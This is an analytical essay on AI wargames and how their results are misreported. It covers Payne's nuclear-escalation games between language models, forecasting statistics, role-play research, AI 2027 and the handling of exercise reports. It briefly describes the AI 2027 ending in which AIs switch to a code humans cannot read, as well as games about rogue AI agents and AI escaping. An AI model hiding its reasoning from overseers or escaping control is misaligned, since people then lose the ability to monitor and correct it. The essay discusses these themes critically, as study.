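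Other outlets changed the unit from scenarios to turns. Common Dreams' headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) sounds as though the models chose a nuclear strike on 95 turns out of 100. The two sides made about 658 moves. Excluding the last turn of each game, Payne counts 28 moves at or above the tactical nuclear level. Even if both players had also used nuclear weapons on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 moves, or about 11 per cent. The error is only in the headline, as the article's opening sentence correctly refers to 95 per cent of the scenarios.

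In 86 per cent of games, the simulation's random accident rule replaced at least one model's chosen action with a more severe one. TechSpot wrongly blamed the models for this, reporting that they "mishandled the fog of war" in 86 per cent of simulations by choosing actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

### Accidents and choices

Critics of the study have correctly objected that accidents, not choices, produced two of its three all-out nuclear wars. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen the last warning before all-out war, and the accident rule raised that choice by one step. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes, and the rule raised that choice by three steps. Both games then ended, so GPT-5.2 could not tell its rival that the attack was unintended. Gemini deliberately chose the third all-out war, in the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action.

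Payne states this plainly in several places but is less clear elsewhere. He writes in one passage that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top level, and in some footnotes that it "chose" strategic nuclear war. The table of percentages for each model also includes accidents without marking them. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in 14 per cent of its games, every time by accident, so a journalist who copied the table accurately would still have reported something false.

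The accident rule also weakens the comparison between models. Payne describes Claude as having a ceiling, because it threatened cities but never attacked them. Claude's highest action, at 850, is only two steps below all-out war, and by Payne's count Claude reached it ten times. Suppose each of those moves carried a 10 per cent chance of an accident, with jumps of one, two and three steps equally likely. Then each had a 1 in 15 chance of becoming an all-out war, and the chance that none of the ten would do so was about 50 per cent, so Claude avoided all-out war partly by luck. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 ever chose to start an all-out nuclear war.

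By the same standard, no model chose all-out nuclear war in 20 of the 21 games, which is also 95 per cent. A reassuring headline could have used that figure and been just as incomplete as the alarming ones.

The objection weakens the finding about tactical weapons less. Accidents changed about 7 per cent of moves, and several tactical strikes are a drastic choice even if the simulation then turns them into something worse. But accidents could affect this finding too. The rule could turn a deployment of tactical weapons, three steps below the line, into a strike. The rival would treat that strike as deliberate and might respond with a tactical strike of its own, which would count as a free choice. Payne doesn't say in how many of the 20 games an accident was the first move across the line, but it could be counted from the code and full results he has put online.

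Making accidents only escalate is defensible in a study of nuclear crises, since people don't fear an accidental retreat. But given that choice, the study would have been better if it had reported the actions the models chose separately from the actions that resulted.

### An entry in the OECD's monitor

The study also appears in an official database of news reports about harm from AI, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The database distinguishes incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's entry, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios*, classifies the study as a hazard, on the grounds that no real-world harm occurred but the models' escalation in simulations suggests a risk if armed forces use such systems to make decisions.

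An AI wrote both the summary and the reasoning, as the entry's label states. A notice warns against reporting the information as the official view of the OECD or its members, so it would be wrong to write that the OECD has declared AI a nuclear hazard. The summary says that the models "chose to deploy nuclear weapons" in 95 per cent of scenarios, but it doesn't mention accidents, deadlines or the scoring rule. It also credits "King's College London and other institutions", although Payne is the paper's only author.

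There is a reasonable case for tracking worrying research in a monitor like this, but counting the entries can mislead. A chart of "AI hazards per year" could treat a study in which a professor deliberately ran 21 simulations as the same kind of event as a near miss at a power station. Anyone who cites the total ought to check how many of the entries are experiments.

### What games between models are evidence of

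Even if everyone had reported the 95 per cent correctly, Panda and Reddie's objection that games between models reveal little about people would still apply. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, so researchers put people in an invented one and watch how they judge under pressure. The players bring professional habits, caution and unspoken beliefs that a survey might never uncover. If models replace the people, the game no longer includes the human judgement it was meant to study.

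Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising. Models learn from published text, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Far fewer writers have explained how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence requires them to sound willing to use their weapons, while officials voice their doubts in private meetings that don't appear in the published text. Panda and Reddie offer this explanation with due caution, and it is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these games. They also misreport the famous 95 per cent figure themselves, writing that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, when the paper gives 100 per cent for that.

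Payne concedes that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. Payne also warns that newer models would soon replace the ones tested, as they since have, and writes that simulations of this kind are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

But the paper also uses the games to test theories about states, and Panda and Reddie's objection is strong here. For example, in the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents but lost all four games against other models. Payne presents this as a challenge to structural realism, the theory that material strength largely decides how states fare. However, the games gave territory to whichever side chose the more escalatory action, so a cautious player was likely to lose. Challenging the theory would require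 evidence about actual states.

Payne's argument about advice is stronger. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios, but armed forces already use models in decision support, where they shape what human strategists discuss. If an officer asks a model for options in a crisis, the model's tendencies matter even if they are nothing like a person's. On that view, data about language models is the relevant evidence.

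The most useful result for this purpose got less attention than the 95 per cent figure. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical line in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. A defence ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. He also acknowledges that the deadline games used different scenarios from the others, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered the paper within a week, highlighted the differences between models. If they give different advice, the outcome of a conflict could depend partly on which model each side has bought.

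Payne worries about models advising leaders, but in his experiment they played cornered leaders themselves. They gave no advice for a human to accept or reject. The word "recommending" in Slashdot's headline *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, reproduced from New Scientist, is therefore inaccurate. A model that plays a desperate president might well give calmer advice as a staff officer, or it might not. The study also had no human players, so it can't show that people would have been more restrained under the same rules. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues put models and human experts through the same crisis and found considerable agreement between them, along with significant differences. They urged policymakers to be cautious about following AI-based recommendations.

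### Where the escalation comes from

In September 2026 League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported results that poorly matched the headlines. They had expected their AI players to escalate. In the first version of their game, the two nuclear-armed states made some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second version, League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the border dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

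They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. They are cautious about this claim because they had only a few runs of each version and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had no assigned goals at first and could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. Either difference could explain the calmer results. Ten of the 30 items on Payne's menu are nuclear, which may itself lead players to expect a nuclear conflict.

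Payne's data give some support to both explanations. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed, which suggests that the game influenced the results. But the three models also behaved differently from one another under the same rules, which is hard to explain unless the models matter too. Nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

More runs of the same design wouldn't settle whether the escalation comes from the models or from the game. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing the same steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They propose keeping the scenario and the model version fixed, and varying whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. They think a few hundred runs would be enough, which is cheap by the standards of wargaming. If the escalation disappears when the goals are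 removed, the earlier studies mostly measured the design of the game, and the behavior behind the headline "AI likes nukes" came from the instructions.

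## Why game outcomes are read as forecasts

Payne counted games between three language models, and some headline writers presented the count as a general habit of AI. Readers often generalize in a similar way from games played by people, assuming that an event is likely in reality because it happened in the game.

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to shut down digital systems. A reader could easily take this as a forecast that a rogue AI will one day lead the United States to shut down its networks. That forecast may turn out to be true, but the four runs support it only if the crisis in the game is likely, real officials would choose as the players did, and any rulings the result depends on match what would happen in the world. The runs also have to be independent enough to count as four pieces of evidence.

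### What the game takes for granted

Readers tend to forget a wargame's first premise because the designers build it into the game. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, discusses a game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played 22 times. Its designers assumed that China had committed to an invasion and that the United States had decided to intervene. All 22 games therefore involved a war, which is not evidence that one is coming.

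A scenario can have good technical support and still be improbable. Shamir and colleagues based their cyberattack scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so officials had some reason to believe that criminals could misuse a model in that way. Officials would need other evidence to judge how likely a national crisis is.

The second premise is about the players' situation as well as who they are. Heath, a RAND researcher, points out that designers usually take the world as it is and add a trigger, such as a clash near Taiwan. Players then start with all the reasons the two countries currently have for staying at peace. Real leaders close to war would probably have gone through years of worsening relations. AI wargames have the same problem. A president facing rogue AI agents might already have dealt with a dozen smaller incidents, and might trust Beijing or the AI companies much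 less, or more, than players do today.

Heath proposes modeling the politics on how countries behaved before and during past wars. Designers of AI wargames can draw on past cyberattacks and pandemics, but they have no national loss-of-control crisis to copy. Most decisions in an AI wargame are political, and Heath argues that political decisions, such as whether to escalate or help an ally, require far more background detail than military ones, because leaders also weigh the economy, domestic politics and diplomacy.

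Rulings matter less for the shutdown example, because the players only said what they wanted. But a reporter who writes that a shutdown would work, or fail, is relying on the judgment of whoever decided that in the game. In the Taiwan game, the United States lost 200 aircraft, 20 warships and two aircraft carriers. Designers can base such losses partly on what is known about missiles and ships, but they have no comparable data on how a superintelligent AI would respond to a shutdown.

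RAND ran the same scenario with four separate groups, so their results aren't fully independent. The fictional government in the scenario was already considering a shutdown, which could have suggested the idea to all four groups. The 50 players' opinions aren't independent either, because players in the same run heard one another's arguments.

Statisticians can discount for this kind of overlap. Suppose any two runs of a game have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always turn out the same. Then 21 runs are worth about four independent runs, because 21 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.2) = 4.2. The 0.2 is only an example, but even a modest overlap like this quickly reduces the value of extra runs.

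### From four out of four to a forecast

Even four fully independent runs leave wide uncertainty about the share of all similar groups that would want a shutdown. If that share were 40 per cent, the chance that four groups in a row would want one would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval excludes shares so low that a result at least this high would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time, and shares so high that a result at least this low would be equally rare. The interval is just under 40 per cent to 100 per cent for four out of four, and about 76 per cent to 99.9 per cent for Payne's 20 out of 21.

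Both intervals describe repeats of the same game. The first covers other groups that RAND might recruit in the same way and give the same briefing, and the second covers further games between the same models under the same rules. Neither includes the chance that the crisis will happen.

The full calculation, for any outcome, is:

chance of the outcome = (chance of the crisis × chance of the outcome if the crisis happens) + (chance of no crisis × chance of the outcome anyway)

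The game is evidence only about the second number in the first bracket, the chance that officials would want a shutdown if such a crisis happened. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a crisis like Robot Insurgency in the next ten years, and that real officials would react as the players did. The chance that a rogue AI leads officials to want a shutdown is then 5 per cent of between 40 and 100 per cent, which is 2 to 5 per cent. If they went through with it half the time, the chance of an actual shutdown would be 1 to 2.5 per cent. A reader who took "four out of four" as a forecast would expect a shutdown to be almost certain.

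The last part of the formula covers shutdowns for other reasons, such as an ordinary cyberattack. These shutdowns would raise the total, but Robot Insurgency isn't evidence about how often they happen.

Someone who thinks the crisis has a 50 per cent chance of happening would conclude from the same four runs that there is a 20 to 50 per cent chance of officials wanting a shutdown. More games can't settle this disagreement. If RAND held 400 runs and every group wanted a shutdown, the lower bound on the chance of officials wanting one in such a crisis would rise from 40 to 99 per cent, but the two forecasts would still differ by a factor of ten.

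The answer also depends on how broadly we define the crisis. An attack by rogue agents that kills exactly 26 people in Los Angeles is extremely unlikely. A serious cyberattack that an AI might have carried out is much more likely, but it covers many situations that RAND's players never faced, so their choices are a weaker guide to how people would respond.

### Why an imagined crisis seems likelier

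Few people do this arithmetic when they read about a game, and psychological research helps explain why the crisis still feels likely to them. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

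In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted. The effect of imagining an outcome appeared in only one of these two measures, so we shouldn't assume that every wargame makes its outcome seem more likely.

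Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they imagined, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only pictured it. This suggests that a clear mental picture can be enough to affect a prediction, even without an argument for why the event would happen. News stories about wargames give readers many such pictures.

Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), concludes that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that this happens because they temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it fits the evidence, which changes what information they look for and how they weigh it, and leads them to neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true can raise their confidence in it.

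A wargame is such a task, because players have to accept the crisis for a few hours for the game to go ahead. They accept the script most completely, since they can argue about everything else. If Koehler is right, playing Robot Insurgency should most strengthen the belief that rogue AI agents could attack, a premise for which the game provides no evidence.

Playing the same scenario many times could add to the effect. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, found that people who repeatedly imagined uncertain events in their own futures came to believe more strongly that those events would happen. The finding may not carry over from personal events to national crises. If it does, facilitators will be the most affected, because they go through the scenario with every new group, and they often write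 the report.

A player who leaves a game more worried may have good reason to be. Someone who assumed that investigators could trace any cyberattack within hours might learn from a former official that they can't. To separate this kind of learning from the effect of imagination, organisers could ask players for probabilities before and after play, and put the same questions to people who only read the scenario. If the readers' estimates rise as much as the players', the discussion probably didn't cause the players' increase.

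### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Detail also makes an outcome seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. But the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

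The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it. Wargame designers add such reasons because players need to know, for example, why the power failed and who might have caused it. Each added reason makes the scenario more convincing but less likely. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening.

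Tversky and Kahneman also found that this error is less common when people are asked for counts instead of percentages. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25 per cent did. A reporter could describe the shutdown example in the same way: "Picture 1,000 possible versions of the next ten years. On these assumptions, the crisis happens in 50 of them, and officials want a shutdown in 20 to 50."

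Experts, too, can come to see an outcome as more likely after imagining how it could happen. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of possible futures for countries such as Canada, then to think through scenarios that could lead to each one and estimate again. They found reasons to raise so many of their estimates that the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who see the world through one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and hold them tentatively. The foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenarios inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs'.

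The same flexibility usually helps foxes. Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their views by 59 per cent of the amount probability theory prescribed, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. An organiser who invites open-minded players therefore gets people who learn well from real evidence but may respond too strongly to an invented story.

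Collins also notes that few experts spontaneously considered the chance that their whole worldview was wrong, instead giving odds that assumed it was right. This could easily happen at a wargame. Suppose a player believes that superintelligence is near, but is only 50 per cent sure, and tells a reporter that there is a 60 per cent chance of a loss of control. If the player assumed that superintelligence is near when giving that figure, the forecast leaves out the equally likely case that it isn't. A reporter should ask what the player assumed.

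### What wargamers claim for their games

Many wargamers would reject the idea that a game's outcome is a forecast. Peter Perla and Robert Rubel, two of the field's best-known theorists, hold that games show what could happen and how players reason. Heath quotes a designer at CNA, an American research organisation, who says the real lessons concern "what's exposed along the way" and that winning or losing matters much less. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that good designers study how a game unfolds more than how it ends, despite headlines about games that end in catastrophe or the loss of a Lithuanian city.

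If this is right, reporters who focus on how the game ended often choose the least informative part of the day. The players' reasons for wanting a shutdown and their arguments about how to carry it out would be more informative to report.

This view also fits Panda and Reddie's objection to replacing players with language models. Cohen adds that a model has no grudge against the facilitator, doesn't forget as people do, and draws on more information than any official could.

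The defence that games reveal possibilities can be weak, because a game shows that something is possible only if its rulings are sound. The Paris game that TIME described, for example, is no evidence that the nanotechnology in its ending could exist. It is better evidence that people could decide to deploy a possibly unsafe model, because informed players made that choice.

Organisers also can't say that a game has nothing to do with likelihood and then recommend government spending because of it. Such a recommendation needs an estimate of how likely the outcome is, though the estimate can come from outside the game.

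### Role-plays that predicted real decisions

Games do sometimes predict what happens. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, once had its executives play the managers of rival generators to find out how a reorganised market would behave. The way they played contradicted what they believed about the market, so they ignored the result. They later tried game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, but it did not help. By then, a manager said, the role-play "had already foretold the future", and the company was worse off for having ignored it.

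In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) tells this story and then reports a proper test, using six real conflicts whose outcomes were known but which few participants would recognise. Some people read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Others, mostly university students, acted out the roles until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green also recruited 21 game theorists. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

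| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Proposed deal to distribute a company's products | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's decision about a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
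| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play forecasts were right more than twice as often as unaided judgement, which did no better than chance. Earlier research had found that showing people the role descriptions did not improve their forecasts, so the benefit seems to come from acting out the conflict with other people. A person reading about a nurses' pay dispute may not foresee how angry the nurses will become when they hear the offer.

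The role-players also did well without much resembling the people they played. *Role Playing* (Armstrong 2001) sensibly advises using players who are somewhat similar to the real decision-makers. But when Green gave the role of chairman in the steel case to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people who were good with numbers, five of the eight groups matched the real decision, compared with five of the nine other groups. In the nurses' dispute, two groups with relevant experience, such as professional mediators and union negotiators, failed to reach any agreement in an hour and a half. When asked what would have happened next, both chose the correct outcome. This evidence is limited, but it makes the junior analysts in RAND's games less worrying than they first appear.

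A single role-play was still wrong about a third of the time. Repeating it helped, because in five of the six conflicts most role-plays matched the real decision. The exception was the artists' protest, where only 4 of 14 matched, though another 9 came close. The number of conflicts matters more than the 158 role-plays for judging how the method would do on a new conflict. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of six is 36 to 99.6 per cent, so six conflicts are too few to show that the method is reliable.

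*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compares forecasts of eight conflicts, including three new ones of types that game theory experts preferred. Role-play forecasts were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for students using their own judgement and 31 per cent for game theorists. The game theorists no longer had their earlier advantage over unaided judgement, but role-play was still more accurate.

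Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that biases in the first study favoured game theory and that role-play's real advantage over it is probably larger than Green found. Armstrong isn't neutral, since Armstrong and colleagues had collected the data for 119 of the 158 role-plays in that study. Replications by researchers with no stake in the method would be stronger evidence than this endorsement.

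Supporters of role-play also cite a military case. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool*, high-ranking American officers used role-play during the Vietnam War to test the strategy of bombing North Vietnam. In the exercise, not bombing produced better results than limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored this finding. The bombing failed to win the war, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Green's experiments are better evidence because each forecast could be checked against a recorded decision.

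### Whether this carries over to AI crises

Green's results support a limited use of AI wargames for prediction. The results concern decisions by a few people with a lot at stake, much like those a cabinet makes in an emergency. If a loss-of-control crisis began and officials had an accurate description of it, a few quick role-plays might well help them predict how Beijing would answer an offer to cooperate.

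Most AI wargames differ from Green's study. The conflicts Green used had already happened, so the first premise was true from the start. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the facts, whereas the designers of an AI wargame have to invent them. Green's players also had to match their result to one item on a short list that included the right answer. Players in Robot Insurgency could recommend almost anything, which makes an exact match with reality much less likely.

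The forecasts were also about what people would decide, and role-play has no particular advantage in predicting what machines will do. Students can act out a strike because they know what it is like to feel underpaid, but a person playing a superintelligent AI has no such experience to draw on. So if a game ends with the AI escaping, Green's 64 per cent gives no reason to expect a real AI to escape, though it may give some reason to expect people to respond as the human teams did.

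Organisers could test their methods in the same way. They could disguise a past cyberattack or AI incident, let several groups play it, and compare the groups' decisions with those of the real companies and officials. RAND could do this with its usual two-turn format and mix of players. If the groups matched the real decisions in most of ten such cases, readers would have a reason to take players' choices in an invented crisis more seriously. However, players might recognise recent incidents, and there are few of them to use.

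### What the exercises contributed to AI 2027

Most organisers say that their games aren't forecasts. The AI 2027 scenario is harder to classify because it is a forecast based partly on games. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and list wargames among their sources, along with trend extrapolation, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. They put the number of tabletop exercises at about 25. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, on the same website, gives the number that informed the scenario as "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, and the total number run as over 30. The figures may date from different times.

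The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project says it starts there because this is the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may consider extreme moves and the future becomes much harder to foresee.

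This is a good reason to hold an exercise, but the exercise can inform only part of the forecast. Players take the superhuman coder and the theft as given, so their games aren't evidence of whether or when either will happen. They may be evidence of what governments and companies would do next.

The results after that point vary. Most games end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Taiwan sometimes gets invaded, and a few games escalate to a world war. Cyberattacks happen in every game, which is unsurprising because the players begin in a world where China has just carried out a major theft of AI and both sides have a very capable AI coder that they can use for hacking. A headline writer could still report cyberattacks as certain to happen.

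Kokotajlo and colleagues are fairly modest about what such work can do. They call predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an "impossible task", but compare the value of attempting it to that of the US military's Taiwan games. They write that describing the whole picture helps them notice questions and connections they had missed, or realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. The AI Futures Project says the exercises have helped inform its own thinking. None of these uses involves treating how often something happened in 25 games as its probability.

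Most of the numbers in AI 2027 come from sources other than its wargames. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, credits separate research papers on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress, AI goals and security with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. For the claim that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in about a year, Alexander cites reasoning about possible speed-ups and a survey of AI researchers. The post doesn't mention the wargames. A critic of the one-year figure would therefore need to challenge the reasoning and the survey, since showing that the games were unrealistic would not weaken either.

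Games informed the AI 2027 scenario, and the exercise now starts from a point in it. If a new group of players ends up in a race between the United States and China, that is weak evidence for the scenario, because the players began in such a race. The same applies to adaptations such as the Sentient Futures game.

Readers can also mistake what kind of forecast the scenario is. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that it shows something like their mode, the most likely outcome, and that their median date for AGI is somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and less in every later year. The mode is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive that year. A scenario with a year in its title can't easily convey this, and the detail makes it harder because,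 as Tversky and Kahneman found, added detail can make a scenario seem more likely.

The story is vivid partly by design. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the material in an engaging style. In the version that ends in disaster, the AIs stop reasoning in English and use a code that people can't read. Alexander hopes that real researchers who face this choice will remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in AI 2027. The warning could be useful if the technical argument behind it is sound. But readers who forget the argument will be about as confident in the warning because they remember the ending, which is a worse reason to believe it.

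Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* suggests that it can be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction, and recommends both. That seems right for a reader who has the time. As a forecast, *AI 2027* has an advantage over most wargame reports because it attaches dates to concrete events and invites others to publish disagreements, so people can later check who was right. A report that players in four runs wanted a shutdown contains no prediction that anyone could check.

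### One result written three ways

A reporter could turn that shutdown result into a forecast: "The United States will shut down its networks when a rogue AI attacks." The sentence is short and clear, but it treats the attack as certain and assumes officials would do what the players wanted.

Written as a conditional finding, it would read: "In each of four runs of a RAND exercise about a deadly cyberattack, players whose fictional government was already considering a shutdown of digital systems favoured one." This is longer, but it describes only what happened, and readers can see that the idea may have come from the script. Saying that all the players favoured a shutdown would require checking the notes, because Smith and colleagues report that the wish came up in every run, which doesn't mean every player shared it.

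The game's outcome can be restated as two questions for further work, which are whether players would still ask for a shutdown if nobody had suggested it, and whether officials would order one after hearing what it would do to hospitals and banks. RAND could test the first by leaving the shutdown out of the briefing for half of its future groups, and the second by giving serving officials an estimate of the damage before they decide.

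## When results are published, withheld or leaked

Readers can check a claim about a wargame only against the material its organisers release. That material may be enough to rerun the game, to criticise its rules, or only to learn that it took place.

### From open files to silence

The most open organisers release enough for others to repeat the exercise. Sentient Futures posted the scenario and role cards of its animal welfare game, and Payne put the code and full results of his nuclear games online. RAND's public reports describe the scenario, the players and the method, but leave out some of what the players saw.

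A public summary gives the findings but few details of how the organisers reached them. Organisers can combine a non-attribution rule with any of the other options. Hoover's Taiwan game had such a rule, for example, and researchers still published what 48 teams decided.

A report with restricted circulation goes only to the participants and to others who need it for their work. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, for example, wrote reports for individual clients. Classification adds legal penalties for disclosure, and the details of the White House's AGI exercises are classified. Some organisers say almost nothing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when Axios asked about their exercises.

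Organisers of AI exercises have rarely explained in public their decisions to publish or withhold results. Governments have had to explain theirs for some pandemic and military exercises because reporters, legislators and campaigners kept asking. The table shows how the contents of four such exercises became public.

| Exercise | Played | How the contents first came out | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|
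| Millennium Challenge 2002 | July–August 2002 | Leaked email, August 2002 | About ten years later |
| Exercise Cygnus | October 2016 | Leaked report, April 2020 | October 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion | January–August 2019 | Draft report in the press, March 2020 | September 2020 |
| Event 201 | October 2019 | Organisers' livestream | Same day |

Secrecy failed in all three cases in the table where officials tried it. The table can't include exercises that stayed secret, so it doesn't show how often secrecy works. The cases are more useful for testing the reasons officials gave.

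### Candour and alarm in the Cygnus dispute

Exercise Cygnus rehearsed Britain's response to an influenza pandemic. More than 950 people took part, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). Public Health England wrote the report on the exercise and concluded that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. Participants received the report in July 2017, but when Covid-19 arrived, the health department refused to give it to the public, members of Parliament, or doctors who threatened to sue.

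The department's internal advice has since become public through the official Covid-19 inquiry. In *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus*, dated 14 May 2020, Dodds (2020) gave ministers the options of continuing to withhold the report, publishing a short summary, or publishing the full report. Dodds recommended full publication, although he thought the arguments were closely balanced. Government lawyers put the chance of losing a freedom of information case at 50 to 70 per cent.

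One argument for withholding came from Dodds, who wrote that ministers and officials need room to discuss an exercise's lessons frankly before they settle on a policy, and that some of the work after Cygnus was unfinished. This is a good reason to delay publication for some months but a poor one three and a half years later, because the less a department had done about a report, the longer it could keep the report private. The advice also contains no example of an exercise that suffered because its report came out. Officials could protect individuals by removing names and quotations, which they were already preparing to do.

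Dodds also feared that publication would bring demands for other exercise reports, and it did. Campaigners obtained several more, which they describe on the website Cygnus Reports. About a year before Covid-19, one exercise had recommended remote consultations with family doctors. The campaigners complain that the reports list lessons with little detail and few specific objectives. The reports were apparently bland even though their writers had little reason to expect the public to read them, which counts against the argument sometimes made that officials will write blandly if they expect publication.

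The other main argument against publication, made by Dodds, was that reading about the extreme measures tested in Cygnus could confuse and worry people during a real pandemic. The Sun ran two pages on a leaked copy on 28 April, and the Guardian put the whole report online on 7 May. Dodds noted that the Sun's story had led to little further coverage. The refusal to publish did more visible damage, as popular comments on social media treated it as part of a pattern of hiding information.

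Secrecy also let people guess at the contents. CrowdJustice's *What are the Government hiding about their response to Covid-19?*, a fundraising page for the doctors' legal case, says the report had uncovered shortages of ventilators and protective equipment. The Sun, which had a copy, criticised the exercise for not looking at volumes of protective equipment. Readers could not settle such a disagreement until they had the text.

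Ministers took another five months to publish. The government later told Parliament, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that it had been cautious because publication might harm the pandemic response. In a letter to the prime minister, the health secretary gave further reasons for publishing (Hancock, 2020, *Publishing the Report into Exercise Cygnus*): the department was late in answering a freedom of information request, and publication offered a chance to tell a "positive narrative" about lessons that had helped against Covid-19.

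The Cygnus report appeared on 20 October 2020 as an annex to the UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020). The accompanying statement said that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Dodds gave ministers a more mixed account, advising that there were no major gaps but that officials had postponed some projects and had not updated the public pandemic strategy of 2011. Two campaigners said the report was exactly what the Guardian had already published, according to Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020).

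### A restricted report that HHS later released in full

Crimson Contagion was a series of influenza exercises run by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The largest, in August 2019, involved 12 states, 19 federal departments and agencies, and 87 hospitals. The final report, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), found that HHS lacked the authority and money to lead the response to a severe pandemic and would need more than $10 billion immediately. It also found that the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines for itself.

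In the report, Robert Kadlec, the HHS official in charge, asks state, local and private partners to act on these findings by writing solutions into their plans. But the handling instructions limit the report to people with a need to know, forbid copying without approval, and require locked storage. Hospitals in the 38 states that had not taken part would have had trouble learning from it.

Officials often withhold a report because it exposes weaknesses, which makes sense if an enemy could exploit them. Here the threat was a virus, so at most other countries competing for masks could have used the list of shortages. Someone requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act in May 2020, and HHS released all 73 pages unredacted in September. The pandemic had made the shortages obvious by then, so the release doesn't prove that the restrictions were pointless in January, but it does suggest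 that they protected little besides the department's reputation.

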